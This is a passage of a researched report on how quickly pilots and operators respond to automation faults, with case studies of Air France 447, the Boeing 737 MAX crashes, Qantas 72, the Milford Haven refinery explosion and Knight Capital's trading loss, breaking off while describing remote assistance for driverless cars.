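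In the first study, the trim ran nose-up and the aircraft stayed flyable. In the second, it ran nose-down, and 13 of the 24 pilots did not recover. The experimenters froze the simulator when the aircraft was about to hit the ground or was flying too fast. One pilot's aircraft was 18 degrees nose-down within 7 seconds and 30 degrees by the end. The median pilot first acted after 6 seconds, so most had noticed something was wrong. Those who did not recover failed either to diagnose the fault or to choose the right remedy, although every pilot knew the autopilot could be overpowered.

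An audible warning made no detectable difference. Half of the pilots in the second study heard a tone when the trim ran away, and seven of them failed to recover, compared with six of those who had no tone. With groups this small, only a very large benefit would have been detectable. The steady, high-pitched tone was also a poor warning, and two pilots in the first study never heard it, possibly because of hearing loss. The result is stronger evidence against that alarm than against alarms in general. A tone that signalled pilots to pull a particular circuit breaker might have worked better.

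The pilots responded no faster on approach than in the climb. This casts doubt on the shorter delay for approaches, though again the groups were small. In the first study, pilots who had recently experienced an autopilot fault tended to respond faster.

These times do not transfer directly to airliners. The pilots flew alone, and those in the second study had last trained on autopilots a median of three years earlier. The simulator did not move, so they could not feel a roll begin. It also made runaway trim more severe than it would be with the real autopilot, which disconnects by itself when this happens. Beringer and Harris concluded that the existing delays seemed adequate for violent faults with a simple remedy, and recommended longer ones for subtle faults.

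### Startle and surprise

*Startle* is a reflex response to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. The muscles tense, the heart speeds up and attention jumps to the source. *Surprise* comes from a mismatch between what a person expected and what is happening, and can occur without a sudden, intense stimulus. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (2026) treats them as distinct responses that may affect pilots differently.

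The reflex passes quickly. In a 1970 laboratory experiment, Thackray and Touchstone played an unexpected burst of loud noise to people doing a manual tracking task. Their tracking was worst in the first five seconds and had largely recovered after about ten. Even so, this recovery took longer than any delay in the FAA's test.

Surprise can last as long as the situation makes no sense to the pilot. In 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots a stall, a wind shear and an engine failure in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots responded well and similarly when the events were presented as in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the events came unexpectedly. GAMA adds that pilots took substantially longer to recognise and react to an event than the FAA's figures even when they expected it, so surprise accounts for only part of the difference.

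### Air France 447: four minutes without a diagnosis

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because the readings no longer agreed. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a *stall*, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed what followed in its 2012 final report.

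| Time after disconnection | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Autopilot disconnects; stall warning soon sounds briefly, twice | One co-pilot takes control and pulls the nose up |
| 11 s | Climbing | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 46 s | Stall warning begins to sound continuously | Flying pilot adds thrust and keeps pulling the nose up |
| About 1 min 5 s | Peaks at about 38,000 feet | Still pulling the nose up |
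| About 1 min 40 s | Stall warning stops; falling at about 10,000 feet a minute | Captain returns |
| About 2 min 10 s | Stall warning restarts | Flying pilot has lowered the nose a little |
| 4 min 23 s | Hits the sea | Nobody has said that the aircraft is stalling |

Nobody on board survived.

The autopilot disconnection was a clear warning, and the co-pilot responded at once. But the crew learned from it only that they had to fly the aircraft themselves, while the instruments they needed were giving false readings. The correct response was to hold a known nose angle and thrust setting until the speed readings returned. The speed probes were working again after about a minute.

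The stall warning then made the problem harder to diagnose. Its software treated the measured angle between the wings and the oncoming air as invalid whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots. The stall was so deep that this happened, and the warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, which is how to recover from a stall, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. A pilot who judged by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. This does not explain the crew's response to the first continuous warning, which sounded for 54 seconds while the pilot kept the nose up. The BEA thought the crew might have dismissed it as false after the brief warnings at the start, or mistaken the shaking of the stall for a sign of flying too fast.

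The BEA concluded that startle played a major role in the first abrupt inputs. Startle plausibly caused those, but it fades in about ten seconds and cannot explain the next four minutes. The crew's failure to make sense of contradictory information fits the rest of the flight better. The BEA also examined 13 other flights on which these aircraft lost reliable airspeed in cruise. Unintended changes of altitude stayed within about 1,000 feet, although four of the crews never correctly identified the fault. Crews could evidently survive this fault without diagnosing it, provided they kept the aircraft flying roughly as it was.

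Regulators have responded slowly. EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-ORO* (2025), guidance from the EU's aviation regulator, traces one safety improvement directly to this accident: a pilot who relieves the captain should receive some of the teamwork training that new captains get, and airlines should set a minimum level of experience for the role.

Accident reports suggest that faults in automation and instruments remain unusually hard for crews to handle. Perez Gago, in *Human Factors Observations in Flightcrew Response to System Failure Events* (2025), analysed investigation reports from 2000 to 2024 and compared them with a study of the 1990s. Crews had become better at handling hydraulic and electrical faults, and messages from the aircraft's alerting system were associated with better responses. For autopilots and instruments, appropriate responses were uncommon in both periods, and alerting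 messages made no substantial difference. The reports cover only events serious enough to investigate, so they leave out many faults that crews corrected without trouble. The contrast between systems is still informative, because a message that a pump has failed largely identifies the fault, while a crew told that the autopilot has disconnected must still find out why.

### Who counts as a representative pilot

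A test pilot who is waiting for a particular fault does not accurately represent a line pilot on a routine passenger flight. The older European guidance therefore set the recognition point at the moment when a pilot in service, not a test pilot, could be expected to see the need to act, though that moment still has to be estimated.

The estimate of pilots' response time affects the system's safety target as well as the autopilot test. FlightGlobal quotes EASA as explaining that manufacturers may rely on the crew's actions when they classify a fault's severity, and this classification sets the safety target. If pilots are slower than the manufacturer assumed, the system may have met too lenient a target. The panel that reviewed the 737 MAX observed that manufacturers seemed to have turned test-flight instructions into a design assumption that pilots will respond correctly within four seconds.

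In December 2025, the manufacturers' association GAMA published *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests*, which gives advice on choosing better test participants. GAMA considers pilots who work for airlines and other operators the closest match to future users. It recommends including some pilots with roughly the minimum hours for the aircraft and, where practical, some with more than 3,000. Where language or culture could affect the result, the sample should ideally include pilots from two or three backgrounds. Test pilots who helped design the system or plan the test should not take part.

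GAMA recommends three to five crews for a certification test, and more than three for new or complex designs. That may be enough to reveal a confusing display but, as in the small takeover experiments with drivers, the sample will probably not include the slowest people. If one crew in 20 would respond too late, a test with five crews has only a 23% chance of including one. It would take 59 crews to raise the chance to 95%. The participants also train on the system shortly beforehand and know that they are in a test, so even representative pilots will probably respond faster than they would after dozens of uneventful flights.

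Even with the right pilots, a reaction-time test can give misleading results if someone interferes with it. In 2020, the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilot reaction times during the recertification of the 737 MAX.

The U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, which Congress enacted in December 2020, bar the FAA from certifying a new airliner design unless the manufacturer has made realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond. Those assumptions must be based on test data, analysis or another technical method, and reflect the scientific consensus on response times. The ban covers passenger aircraft with 30 or more seats and their cargo versions, but takes effect only the day after the FAA issues regulations that follow from an expert review of such assumptions.

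## Flight controls that acted against the crew: the Boeing 737 MAX and Qantas 72

Congress passed its 2020 law on pilots' response times after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on board died. On each flight, a single faulty sensor caused software to push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots had switches that could stop this. A different Lion Air crew had used them the day before the first crash, on the aircraft that later crashed, and landed safely.

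### How MCAS pushed the nose down

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing's tests showed that these engines made the nose tend to rise further when it was already high. Boeing made some changes to the aircraft's shape and added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

MCAS acted on the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. A 737 pilot raises or lowers the nose briefly by pulling or pushing the control column, which moves the elevator, a hinged panel at the back of the stabiliser. To trim the aircraft, the pilot uses an electric motor to tilt the whole stabiliser. The stabiliser is much larger than the elevator, so if it is tilted too far nose-down, the pilot cannot hold the nose up even with the column fully back.

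Boeing designed MCAS for manual flight at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. In the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report from September 2019, investigators describe how the original version worked:

1. MCAS became active when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold.
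2. It then tilted the stabiliser nose-down for up to about 10 seconds.
3. When the measured angle fell below the threshold, it moved the stabiliser back.
4. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with thumb switches on the control wheel. If the measured angle was still high 5 seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again.

When the sensor works, MCAS stops once lowering the nose has reduced the angle of attack. If the sensor is stuck at a high reading, each correction by the pilot only delays the next nose-down movement by 5 seconds.

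Incomplete corrections can also add up. On the Ethiopian flight, a full MCAS input moved the stabiliser by 2.5 units on the pilots' trim scale. If a pilot restores only 2 units each time, five such inputs leave the aircraft as far out of trim as one uncorrected full input.

The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, alternating between them. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, contrasts this with the MCAS on a US Air Force tanker, which used two sensors.

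Two *cutout switches* between the pilots disconnect the electric motor from the stabiliser. This stops MCAS, but it also disables the thumb switches, so the pilots have to trim by turning a large wheel beside their seats. On the previous generation of 737, one of the two switches cut off only the automatic commands and left the thumb switches working.

### Lion Air: one crew landed and the next crashed

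Before the aircraft left Denpasar for Jakarta on 28 October 2018, a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor on its left side. In flight, this sensor showed an angle about 20 degrees higher than the one on the right. As the nose lifted for take-off, the captain's *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, switched on and stayed on for the whole flight. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings were lower than the first officer's, and alerts warned of the disagreement.

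When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. They trimmed it back up, and this happened several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain moved the cutout switches to off, then on again. The problem returned almost immediately, so he switched them off again and left them off, and the crew trimmed by hand until they landed. A third pilot was travelling in the cockpit and, according to the House committee's staff, recognised what was happening and told the crew what to do.

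This crew had a working trim motor while they diagnosed the fault, a working trim wheel after they switched the motor off, and an extra person watching. But in the maintenance log, the captain recorded only the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light, leaving out the stick shaker and the use of the cutout switches. The next crew therefore did not learn that switching off the motor had solved the problem.

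On flight 610 the next morning, the captain's stick shaker again started at take-off. The first officer asked air traffic control what altitude and speed their radar showed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down, and the crew trimmed it back up. After a second MCAS input, they extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the next six minutes.

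The crew countered each of these inputs, but only partly at the end. By then, according to Indonesia's final report, the captain had handed control to the first officer, who trimmed for shorter periods. The thumb switches worked throughout the flight, and the crew never used the cutout switches.

Leaving the flaps out would also have kept MCAS from acting. The crew had no reason to know this, because Boeing had not told most MAX pilots that MCAS existed.

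### Ethiopian 302: the right switches, too far out of trim

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add new instructions to the MAX flight manual. If a false angle-of-attack reading caused repeated nose-down trim, pilots were to set the trim switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight. A note added that they could first use the electric trim to relieve the force on the column.

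The crew of Ethiopian 302 therefore had information that both Lion Air crews had lacked. Shortly after take-off, the reading from their left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. The manufacturer concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane. The captain's stick shaker started, and a general caution light came on. The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot. It engaged on the third attempt but disconnected after 33 seconds.

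The table shows what happened after the flaps retracted. It combines the NTSB's account with figures from *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, a page by the French investigators (the BEA) that includes the Ethiopian summary. The times are approximate, and a lower stabiliser number means more nose-down trim.

| Time after MCAS first acted | Stabiliser | Crew |
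|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 s | MCAS moves it from 4.6 to 2.1 units | Captain pulls on the column with a force of over 40 kg |
| 12 s | Hardly changes | Captain trims nose-up for 2 seconds |
| 19 s | MCAS moves it nose-down again | Captain keeps pulling |
| 26 to 35 s | Returns to 2.3 units | Captain trims nose-up for 9 seconds; crew use the cutout switches |
| 40 s | MCAS commands more nose-down trim, but the motor is off | Captain keeps pulling |
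| 3 min 9 s | Moves slightly | Motor is on again; crew trim nose-up twice, very briefly |
| 3 min 18 s | MCAS moves it from 2.3 to 1 unit | Pilots pull with about 45 kg |
| 3 min 41 s | Recording ends in a steep dive | |

The crew found the right switches within about 35 seconds, faster than the Lion Air crew that landed safely. But they switched off the motor while the stabiliser was still far too nose-down. The captain's 9 seconds of trimming had cancelled the second MCAS input but not the first, and he still had to pull with about 36 kg of force to keep the aircraft level.

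For the next two and a half minutes, the cutout switches prevented MCAS from moving the stabiliser, as designed. The crew still had to undo the movement MCAS had already made.

### Trimming by hand at high speed

According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the first officer tried to trim by hand and said it was not working. The trim wheel was connected to the stabiliser, but the air pressed on the tail too hard for him to turn the wheel.

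This pressure grows with the square of the speed. The captain had selected 238 knots, but the aircraft reached 360 to 375, above its limit of 340. At 360 knots, the pressure is about 2.3 times as high as at 238. The captain's pulling also made trimming harder, because the raised elevator pushed the rear of the stabiliser down while the first officer was trying to tilt its front edge down.

Manuals for early 737s described a way around this. The pilots ease off the column, let the nose drop, turn the wheel while the load is lower and then pull up again, repeating this until the aircraft is in trim. The aircraft loses height each time. The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches at 9,100 feet above sea level, which was less than 1,500 feet above the airport they had just left, at 7,656 feet.

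Reducing the engines' thrust would have made the wheel easier to turn, but the engines stayed at take-off power. The false sensor reading had prevented the *autothrottle*, which sets thrust automatically, from changing to its climb mode. The BEA thinks the crew probably never noticed this second unannounced fault, which made the first one harder to correct.

The crew probably turned the motor back on because they could not trim by hand. This went against the FAA's instruction, but it let them use the thumb switches again, which were the only quick way to raise the nose. They pressed the switches only briefly, and MCAS activated for the last time 5 seconds later.

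### Boeing's four assumptions about pilots

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS input in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four severity categories, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major failure might make the aircraft harder to control or give the crew more work, but should not destroy the aircraft. The rating depended on how pilots would respond, and Boeing told the NTSB that it had assumed that:

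- pilots readily recognise an unwanted control movement and can counter it by using the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure
- countering it does not take exceptional skill or strength
- pilots immediately trim away any heavy force on the column
- trained crews follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. Each assumption reasonably describes what a good pilot should do. However, using them to predict what pilots will do means assuming that each human step in the intervention has a 100% chance of success.

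According to the House committee's staff, the rating was not severe enough to require a second sensor. Boeing's confidence in the pilots therefore helped to justify a design that made it more likely they would have to intervene.

### Alerts missing from the simulator test

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose going down, and feel the column getting heavier. Pilots train for a very similar failure, called a *runaway stabiliser*, and know to use the cutout switches to stop it.

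The test did not include a false sensor reading. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study the response to an unwanted MCAS input regardless of the cause. But on a real flight, a single bad angle-of-attack sensor also activates the stick shaker and the alerts about disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes, because the aircraft uses the angle of attack to detect stalls and to correct its airspeed and altitude readings.

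These warnings call for different actions. A stick shaker calls for lowering the nose, and disagreeing airspeeds call for a checklist in which the pilots set a known nose angle and thrust. The unwanted trim calls for the runaway stabiliser procedure. Nothing in the cockpit showed the crew that all these symptoms had the same cause. The MAX was meant to have an alert for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors, but it did not work on most aircraft because the software made it depend on an optional display.

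MCAS also did not behave quite like a runaway stabiliser, because it stopped when the pilot trimmed and started again 5 seconds later. Another system on the 737 routinely turns the trim wheel during manual flight, so a moving wheel was not alarming in itself.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. It compared the two accidents with Air France 447, whose crew also received many messages but no diagnosis. The evidence comes from only three flights, but none of the crews responded as Boeing had assumed.

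### The ten-second response that Boeing rated catastrophic

Boeing had evidence that slow responses could be fatal. In 2012, its pilots simulated a runaway stabiliser during a tightening turn. One pilot, with help from a colleague, responded in about 4 seconds. Another took more than 10 seconds to use the cutout switch and found the result "catastrophic" because it was impossible to stop the aircraft from flying too fast.

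An engineer asked colleagues at the time whether they should rate the failure as catastrophic, assuming that not all pilots would recognise it quickly enough. Boeing repeated the 10-second finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee's staff found no sign that anyone at Boeing had told the FAA about the finding, and the MAX's chief engineer said he learned of it only while preparing for his interview with the staff in 2020.

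The finding shows that the outcome depended strongly on response time within a range that is normal for pilots. The typical pilot in the FAA's light-aircraft study took longer than 10 seconds to cut the power to a runaway trim motor. Not every pilot had only 10 seconds to save the aircraft, however. The test involved a demanding turn, and both accident crews kept flying for minutes by pulling and trimming.

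Boeing's engineers also discussed the other weaknesses of MCAS before the FAA approved the aircraft. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, a test pilot found that MCAS kept undoing his trim. A colleague replied that this was probably not a safety issue, except that pilots could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". This happened to the pilots of Lion Air 610 before it crashed.

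At a meeting that month, the engineers decided against a redesign. According to the minutes, a false high reading would also set off other systems, such as the stick shaker, and MCAS would be small in comparison. The engineers took these extra warnings as a reason to worry less about MCAS, and do not seem to have considered that the warnings could stop pilots from noticing it.

One party's staff wrote the House report, and its tone is harsh. Its account of these discussions is still strong evidence because it quotes Boeing's own emails and test records.

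### Could the Ethiopian crew have recovered?

Ethiopia's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (EAIB, 2022) names MCAS's repeated nose-down inputs, triggered by a false sensor reading, as the only probable cause of the second crash. It describes the system's activation as "unrecoverable". Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302* quotes the full wording.

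The American investigators disagreed that the aircraft was unrecoverable. In comments on a draft of the report, they accepted that MCAS had played a central part, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. They wanted the report to list the crew's handling of the event among the causes. Ethiopia left these comments out of its final report, so the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself.

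The BEA also agreed with Ethiopia about MCAS but criticised its analysis of the crew, noting that their difficulties began before MCAS activated. When the stick shaker went off, the crew should have followed the stall procedure, which includes disengaging the autopilot and autothrottle. Instead, the captain kept trying to engage the autopilot and left the autothrottle on. The two pilots hardly discussed what was wrong, and the first officer, who had about 300 hours of flying experience, seems to have been overwhelmed. The airline had sent out the new MCAS information through an app that could not confirm that pilots had read and understood it.

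The crew could probably have recovered the aircraft for at least the first half-minute after MCAS acted. If the captain had held the thumb switch until the column felt light and only then used the cutout switches, the crew would not have needed much force on the trim wheel. In later simulator sessions, pilots said that trimming until the force was gone felt instinctive, but they were not in danger and presumably knew what was coming.

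But the fact that a crew could recover does not mean it was likely to. To save the aircraft, the crew had to ignore a stall warning, recognise a system they had only recently read about, and do two things in the right order close to the ground. The Ethiopian report goes too far in calling the aircraft unrecoverable, but it has the stronger argument about prevention, because a design that compared two sensors would have protected even a crew that performed poorly. The BEA is right that the crew's mistakes deserve study, since a stick shaker and false airspeeds can also confuse pilots on aircraft without MCAS.

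None of this contradicts the NTSB's 2019 report on Boeing's assumptions. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said in a news release that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions. The disagreement also has a political side, because the Ethiopian government owns the airline and Boeing is an American company.

### Qantas 72: two seconds without control

The pilots of the MAX could always move the controls, though in the end not far enough, whereas the captain's sidestick on Qantas flight 72 briefly had no effect. The aircraft, an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 with 315 people on board. Its sidestick sends a signal to computers, which determine how to move the elevator.

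*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, traces the Qantas 72 accident to one of three units that measure the aircraft's motion and the surrounding air. At 37,000 feet, the unit began sending brief false values, or spikes, labelled as valid. The autopilot disconnected, and the captain took manual control. Contradictory warnings sounded on and off, some for a stall (flying too slowly) and others for an overspeed (flying too fast). The captain compared his instruments with the first officer's and the standby set, decided not to trust his own, and flew by the others.

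Two minutes after the first spike, the aircraft pitched sharply nose-down. The captain pulled back on the sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It then behaved normally, and he brought it back to its previous altitude after it had lost 690 feet. It pitched down again less than three minutes later, and his sidestick again had no effect for at least two seconds.

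The A330 already had the kind of protection the original MCAS lacked, because its computers compared the angle of attack from all three units. If one of the two values they normally used differed from the others, they ignored it and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. But if another spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted it as real. They then calculated that the nose was dangerously high and pushed it down.

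The first drop threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. The captain responded almost immediately, so a faster pilot could not have prevented these injuries. He lacked what Sterz and colleagues call causal power at the only moment when it would have protected the passengers.

The ATSB found that none of the messages before the first drop warned of a problem with the flight controls. Afterwards, new messages kept moving to the top of the list, and the crew could not clear them or silence the alarms. They never found out what was wrong. They diverted to Learmonth and landed about 50 minutes after the first drop, with the captain flying by hand.

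The ATSB judged the Qantas crew's response timely and appropriate. The crew also had advantages the MAX crews did not. They were seven miles up, each false command lasted less than two seconds, and the aircraft did not stay out of position afterwards. The captain could recover without diagnosing the fault because the computers returned control to him.

This is the only known case of the fault in more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft, and the ATSB found that this rate was within the limit that certification rules allow for a "hazardous" failure. Airbus first gave crews a procedure for dealing with the faulty unit, then redesigned the software so that such spikes could not push the nose down again.

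### What changed after the crashes

Aviation authorities grounded the MAX in March 2019. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020 under an airworthiness directive that required new software and other changes.

| Original design | After the redesign |
|---|---|
| MCAS used one sensor | It compares both, and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS acted again and again while the reading stayed high | It acts once each time the angle of attack becomes high |
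| Repeated inputs could overpower the elevator | The pilots can always control the nose with the column alone |
| The sensor disagreement alert did not work on most aircraft | The alert is standard |
| Most pilots did not know about MCAS | Pilots train for MCAS faults in a simulator before they fly the MAX |

The first three changes matter most because they don't depend on how quickly the crew responds. With two sensors, the software can detect that one is wrong but not which one, so the safe choice is to switch MCAS off. Comparing sensors can still fail, as happened on Qantas 72, if the faulty data arrive in a pattern the designers did not foresee. The limit on how far MCAS can move the stabiliser still protects the crew in that case.

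Even with the software, a bad sensor can still make the stick shaker vibrate for a whole flight and cause the airspeed readings to differ. EASA therefore let crews stop a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker. In 2022, Congress required Boeing to equip the MAX with a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, and with a system that checks the two angle-of-attack sensors against a value calculated from other data. The deadlines depend on when the FAA certifies the largest version, the MAX 10.

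In its 2019 report, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, most of which apply to more than the MAX. It asked that manufacturers who assume pilots will respond quickly and correctly to a failure consider every alert the failure could set off, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might respond differently. It also asked for better methods of testing such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that show pilots which action is most urgent.

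Congress turned part of this into law in 2020. Besides the ban on unrealistic assumptions about pilots' response times, the law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. It also requires new airliner designs to have alerting systems that help crews decide what to do first, although Congress later exempted the two MAX versions still awaiting approval.

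## Operators who watch many systems at once

The Qantas and 737 MAX crews had one aircraft to look after and two pilots to do it. In a refinery control room, one person may look after hundreds of valves, pumps and vessels, and a remote assistant for driverless cars may get a question from any car in a fleet of thousands. These arrangements are affordable because most of the equipment needs no help most of the time. The operator's workload is

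*workload = problems per hour × hours needed for each problem*

If an alarm sounds every 10 minutes and takes 3 minutes to deal with, the operator is busy 30% of the time. If ten alarms sound within 10 minutes, they take 30 minutes to deal with, so most of them have to wait.

Problems also tend to occur together because they often have a common cause. A hundred pumps that wear out separately will rarely fail in the same hour, but a power cut stops them all at once. An operator who copes easily on an average day may therefore be overwhelmed in an emergency.

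### Alarm limits in process plants

The usual limits on how many alarms a plant operator should receive come from Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) and ISA-18.2, a 2009 standard from the International Society of Automation. Publication 191 first appeared in 1999 and is now in its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024). Using both documents, the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines an *alarm flood* as a rate of alarms higher than the operator can effectively manage, for example more than ten in 10 minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in 10 minutes.

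According to the engineering company ABB, EEMUA 191 recommends a long-term average of less than one alarm per 10 minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first 10 minutes after a major upset. The automation supplier Emerson lists slightly looser targets and the levels at which a plant should take action.

| Measure | Target | Take action |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator in 10 minutes | 1 to 2 | Above 3 |
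| Share of time in alarm flood | Below 1% | Above 5% |
| Share of alarms with high priority | About 5% | Above 15% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for over 24 hours | Fewer than 5 on any day | More than 5 |

A plant needs the separate limit on alarm floods because an average can hide them. An operator who gets 140 alarms in a day is within the EEMUA average, even if 100 of them sound in the same 10 minutes.

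Many plants are far from these targets. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) warns that meeting them may mean cutting alarms by a factor of about ten, and that companies struggle to do this without leaving operators less aware of the plant. Removing an alarm reduces false alarms but risks missing a real fault, the same trade-off that Ford faced with emergency braking. The number of alarms is also only a rough measure of how hard they are to handle. Ten alarms that obviously come from one failed pump may be easier to deal with than three that call for different actions, as the 737 MAX's cockpit alerts did.

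Designers can also give operators time to get through the first flood of alarms. Nuclear regulators in Britain and Germany generally expect automatic protection to keep a reactor safe for about 30 minutes after a fault without action from the control room. In chemical plants, this period varies with the hazard and the company's rules, and is often shorter.

### Milford Haven: 275 alarms in 11 minutes

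On the morning of 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and lightning started a fire in one of its units. Staff kept another unit running, and about five hours later some 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped from it and exploded, injuring 26 people.

*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes a control system that showed a valve as open when it was shut. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel and could leave only through the pressure relief system. That system was not designed to carry so much liquid, and a pipe eventually broke.

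In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. That is 25 times the threshold for an alarm flood. Even if they had divided the alarms evenly between them, each operator would have had less than 5 seconds to read, understand and respond to each alarm.

HSE found that too many alarms made the operators respond less effectively, and that the screens did not give them the overview of the process they needed. The operators could have discovered the valve's false reading, an unannounced fault, by comparing how much liquid was entering the vessel with how much was leaving. That comparison is hard to make from screens that each show one part of the plant, especially while alarms keep sounding.

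The flood explains only part of the accident, because the operators had several hours before those last 11 minutes. HSE also criticised poor maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Shutting it down was the most useful intervention available, since the operators could have done it without knowing which valve was stuck.

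### Knight Capital: 45 minutes of unwanted trades

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a fault in its trading software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the incident in detail in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

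The fault was in SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep buying shares after it had filled an order for 1,000.

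In July 2012, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the last one, where the setting still started Power Peg. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

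The first signs were 97 emails that an internal system sent to a group of staff, starting at 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened. The emails named SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. They averaged about 11 every 10 minutes, enough to count as a flood in a control room, though they all pointed to the same problem. A single alarm that somebody had to acknowledge would probably have been more useful.

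The eighth server received 212 customer orders when the market opened at 9:30. Over the next 45 minutes, SMARS sent millions of orders and traded more than 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened. They could not quickly tell where these came from, because the account holding them collected unmatched trades from several sources. The monitoring tool sounded no alarms and did not display the limits, so anyone watching it had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures wrong.

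The account had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. If the positions grew at a steady pace, they passed that limit in less than a second. Nobody could have intervened that fast, but a person who cut SMARS off from the market after 5 minutes would have prevented most of the unwanted trades.

Knight's technology team tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, apparently because they thought the newest change had caused the trouble, which is usually a sensible guess. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so all eight servers were now sending unwanted orders.

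The team could have stopped the losses but had no guidance on when to do so. The SEC found that Knight needed clear rules for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting SMARS would have interrupted service to customers, which may be why staff looked for a repair first. With a rule agreed beforehand, they would not have had to weigh that interruption while Knight was losing about $10 million a minute.

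Automatic limits would have been better still. The SEC notes that SMARS could have compared the orders it sent with those it received, and that Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market, but it changed only that system in response. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls against erroneous orders.

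### How remote assistance for driverless cars works

Companies that run driverless cars employ people in operations centres to help when a car meets something it cannot interpret. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they do this. All seven replies, including one from the driverless lorry company Aurora (2026), describe similar arrangements.

The car usually starts the exchange by sending a request, for example when it comes to an unusual road closure. An assistant sees the view from the car's cameras and, at some companies, what the car plans to do next. The assistant answers a question, approves the plan or suggests another path, and the car's software then decides whether the suggestion is safe to follow. In an example from Waymo's letter, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

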